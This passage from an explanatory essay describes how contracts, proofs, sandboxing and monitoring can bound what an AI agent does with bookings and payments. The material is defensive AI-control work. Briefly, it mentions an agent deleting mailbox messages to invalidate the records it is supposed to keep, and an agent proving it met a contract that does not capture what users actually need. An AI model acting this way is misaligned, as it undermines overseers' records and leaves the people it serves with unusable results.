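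Even an entirely digital property can be too broad to prove in practice. One participant in the exchange asked how anyone could prove that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. The proof would need a description of every server the program might contact, including bugs that nobody has found. A proof that the program contacts only one listed server needs no such description. Proofs are much more realistic for rules about what a system itself does than for rules about everything that might follow from it.

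Dickson also predicted that AI would do little to ease the hardest parts of this work, the models and data, until it was too late. He did expect AI to help with proofs, and the verification of Signal's code in four weeks supports him on that point, but faster proofs don't help with models or data.

### When obeying a contract makes the world safe

In the contracts designed by Ciliberto and colleagues, the Airlock guarantees that its records satisfy the agreed clauses. They also state what else must be true before this protects anything outside the records. Let w be the actual state of the world and s the Airlock's record of it. They write ρ(w, s) to mean that the record is a valid description of the world, and C(s) to mean that the record satisfies the clauses. Two further conditions connect the record to safety:

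- Fidelity: the record is a valid description when the contract starts, and every call and control step keeps it valid throughout.
- Adequacy: if ρ(w, s) and C(s), then Safe(w). In other words, whenever a valid record satisfies the clauses, the world is safe in the sense the parties have defined.

The proof is short. The record is valid at the start, fidelity keeps it valid during every later operation, and the Airlock keeps it within the clauses. So ρ(w, s) and C(s) are both true at every moment until the contract closes, and Safe(w) follows by adequacy.

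A travel budget shows where the conditions come from. For each booking, let r be the amount the Airlock reserves in its records, u the limit on the payment instruction it issues, and a the amount the hotel actually charges. The argument needs three facts:

1. u ≤ r, because the Airlock records each reservation before it issues the instruction, and nobody else can issue one.
2. a ≤ u, because the payment provider refuses any charge above the limit.
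3. All the reservations together come to at most 2,000 euros, because the contract's clause requires it.

The actual charges therefore also come to at most 2,000 euros. The Airlock's developer can prove that the software records reservations first, and its operator has to protect the payment credentials. The second fact depends on the payment provider's cooperation, which no proof about the Airlock can replace. If the provider keeps to its limits and nobody can issue new instructions, this protection continues after the contract has closed and the Airlock has stopped running.

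The parties also have to decide what each record means. "The hotel confirmed the booking at 10:02" stays true if the hotel later cancels, while "The room is booked" becomes false. The first record is much easier to keep valid, but it supports a weaker conclusion, which may not establish what the parties care about. More cautious records can therefore improve fidelity while reducing adequacy.

Adequacy can also hold for the wrong definition of safety. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. An agent could then prove that it met the contract even though the family couldn't use the bookings.

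**Isolation.** An agent that can act outside the Airlock may invalidate the records. For example, it could delete messages from a mailbox while one of the Airlock's tools was reading it. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore run the agent in a sandbox without access to the Airlock's files, memory or passwords. Its only network connection, if the contract allows one, is to the provider of its AI model. They prove that under these conditions, any tool description that is correct when no agent is running stays correct whichever agent runs. The sandbox restricts only the agent, so the descriptions must still cover anything that hotels, banks and other people may do.

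**Who answers for each assumption.** Ciliberto and colleagues suggest drawing the whole argument as a tree, with the safety claim at the top and the assumptions that support it below. The parties then deal with each assumption in one or more of four ways:

- someone proves it from more basic assumptions;
- a named party takes responsibility for keeping it true;
- testing or monitoring reduces the risk that it fails;
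- the parties accept the risk.

If the payment provider changes who may issue instructions, the tree shows which contracts depended on the old rule. This wouldn't have prevented the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, but it would have given someone the job of checking how the network and disk behave. A named party can still be wrong or dishonest, but the injured side has someone to hold to account after a failure. Compensation can make up for a lost payment more easily than for a leaked passport.

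### From the ledger to the supplier

Suppose the purchasing agent's ledger has a confirmed entry of 240 euros for invoice 17. The manager can conclude that the supplier was paid only if every link in the table holds.

| What must be true | What can support it |
|---|---|
| Only the code that handles the bank's confirmations wrote the entry | a proof about the agent's software |
| The confirmation came from the bank, and nobody altered it | a proof that the software checks the bank's digital signature, if the bank has kept its signing key secret |
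| The software read the right invoice number and amount | a proof about the code that reads messages, if the bank follows the agreed format |
| The computer ran the verified program without a fault | remote attestation, hardware tests and monitoring |
| "Confirmed" means that the bank has sent the money, not just accepted the request | the bank's written rules, and a comparison with account statements |
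| The bank did what its message reports | account statements, audits and the supplier's own records |
| The destination account belongs to the supplier | a check with the supplier through a separate channel |
| The money arrived, and nobody reversed the payment | the supplier's confirmation, and later account statements |

The first three links are mostly about software, so proofs can largely establish them. The fifth depends partly on what certain words mean, which the company and the bank can agree on in writing. But only observation can show that the bank follows its rules, that the account is the supplier's and that the money arrived. Ciliberto and colleagues similarly note that having the authority to order a payment doesn't guarantee that the payment service completes the transfer.

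The company can measure these links by choosing past payments at random and asking suppliers whether the money arrived. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent checks find no failure is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. After 300 checks without a failure, the company can rule out a failure rate above 1% with about 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier calculation, it would need about 30,000 checks without a failure.

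Even then, the result applies only while conditions stay the same. A bank can change its software, and a thief can wait until the checks are over before replacing a supplier's account number, so the company has to keep measuring after the proof is finished. It can also make the agent's report match the evidence. The statement "The bank confirmed a payment of 240 euros for invoice 17" depends only on the links up to the bank's message, while "The supplier received 240 euros" depends on all of them.
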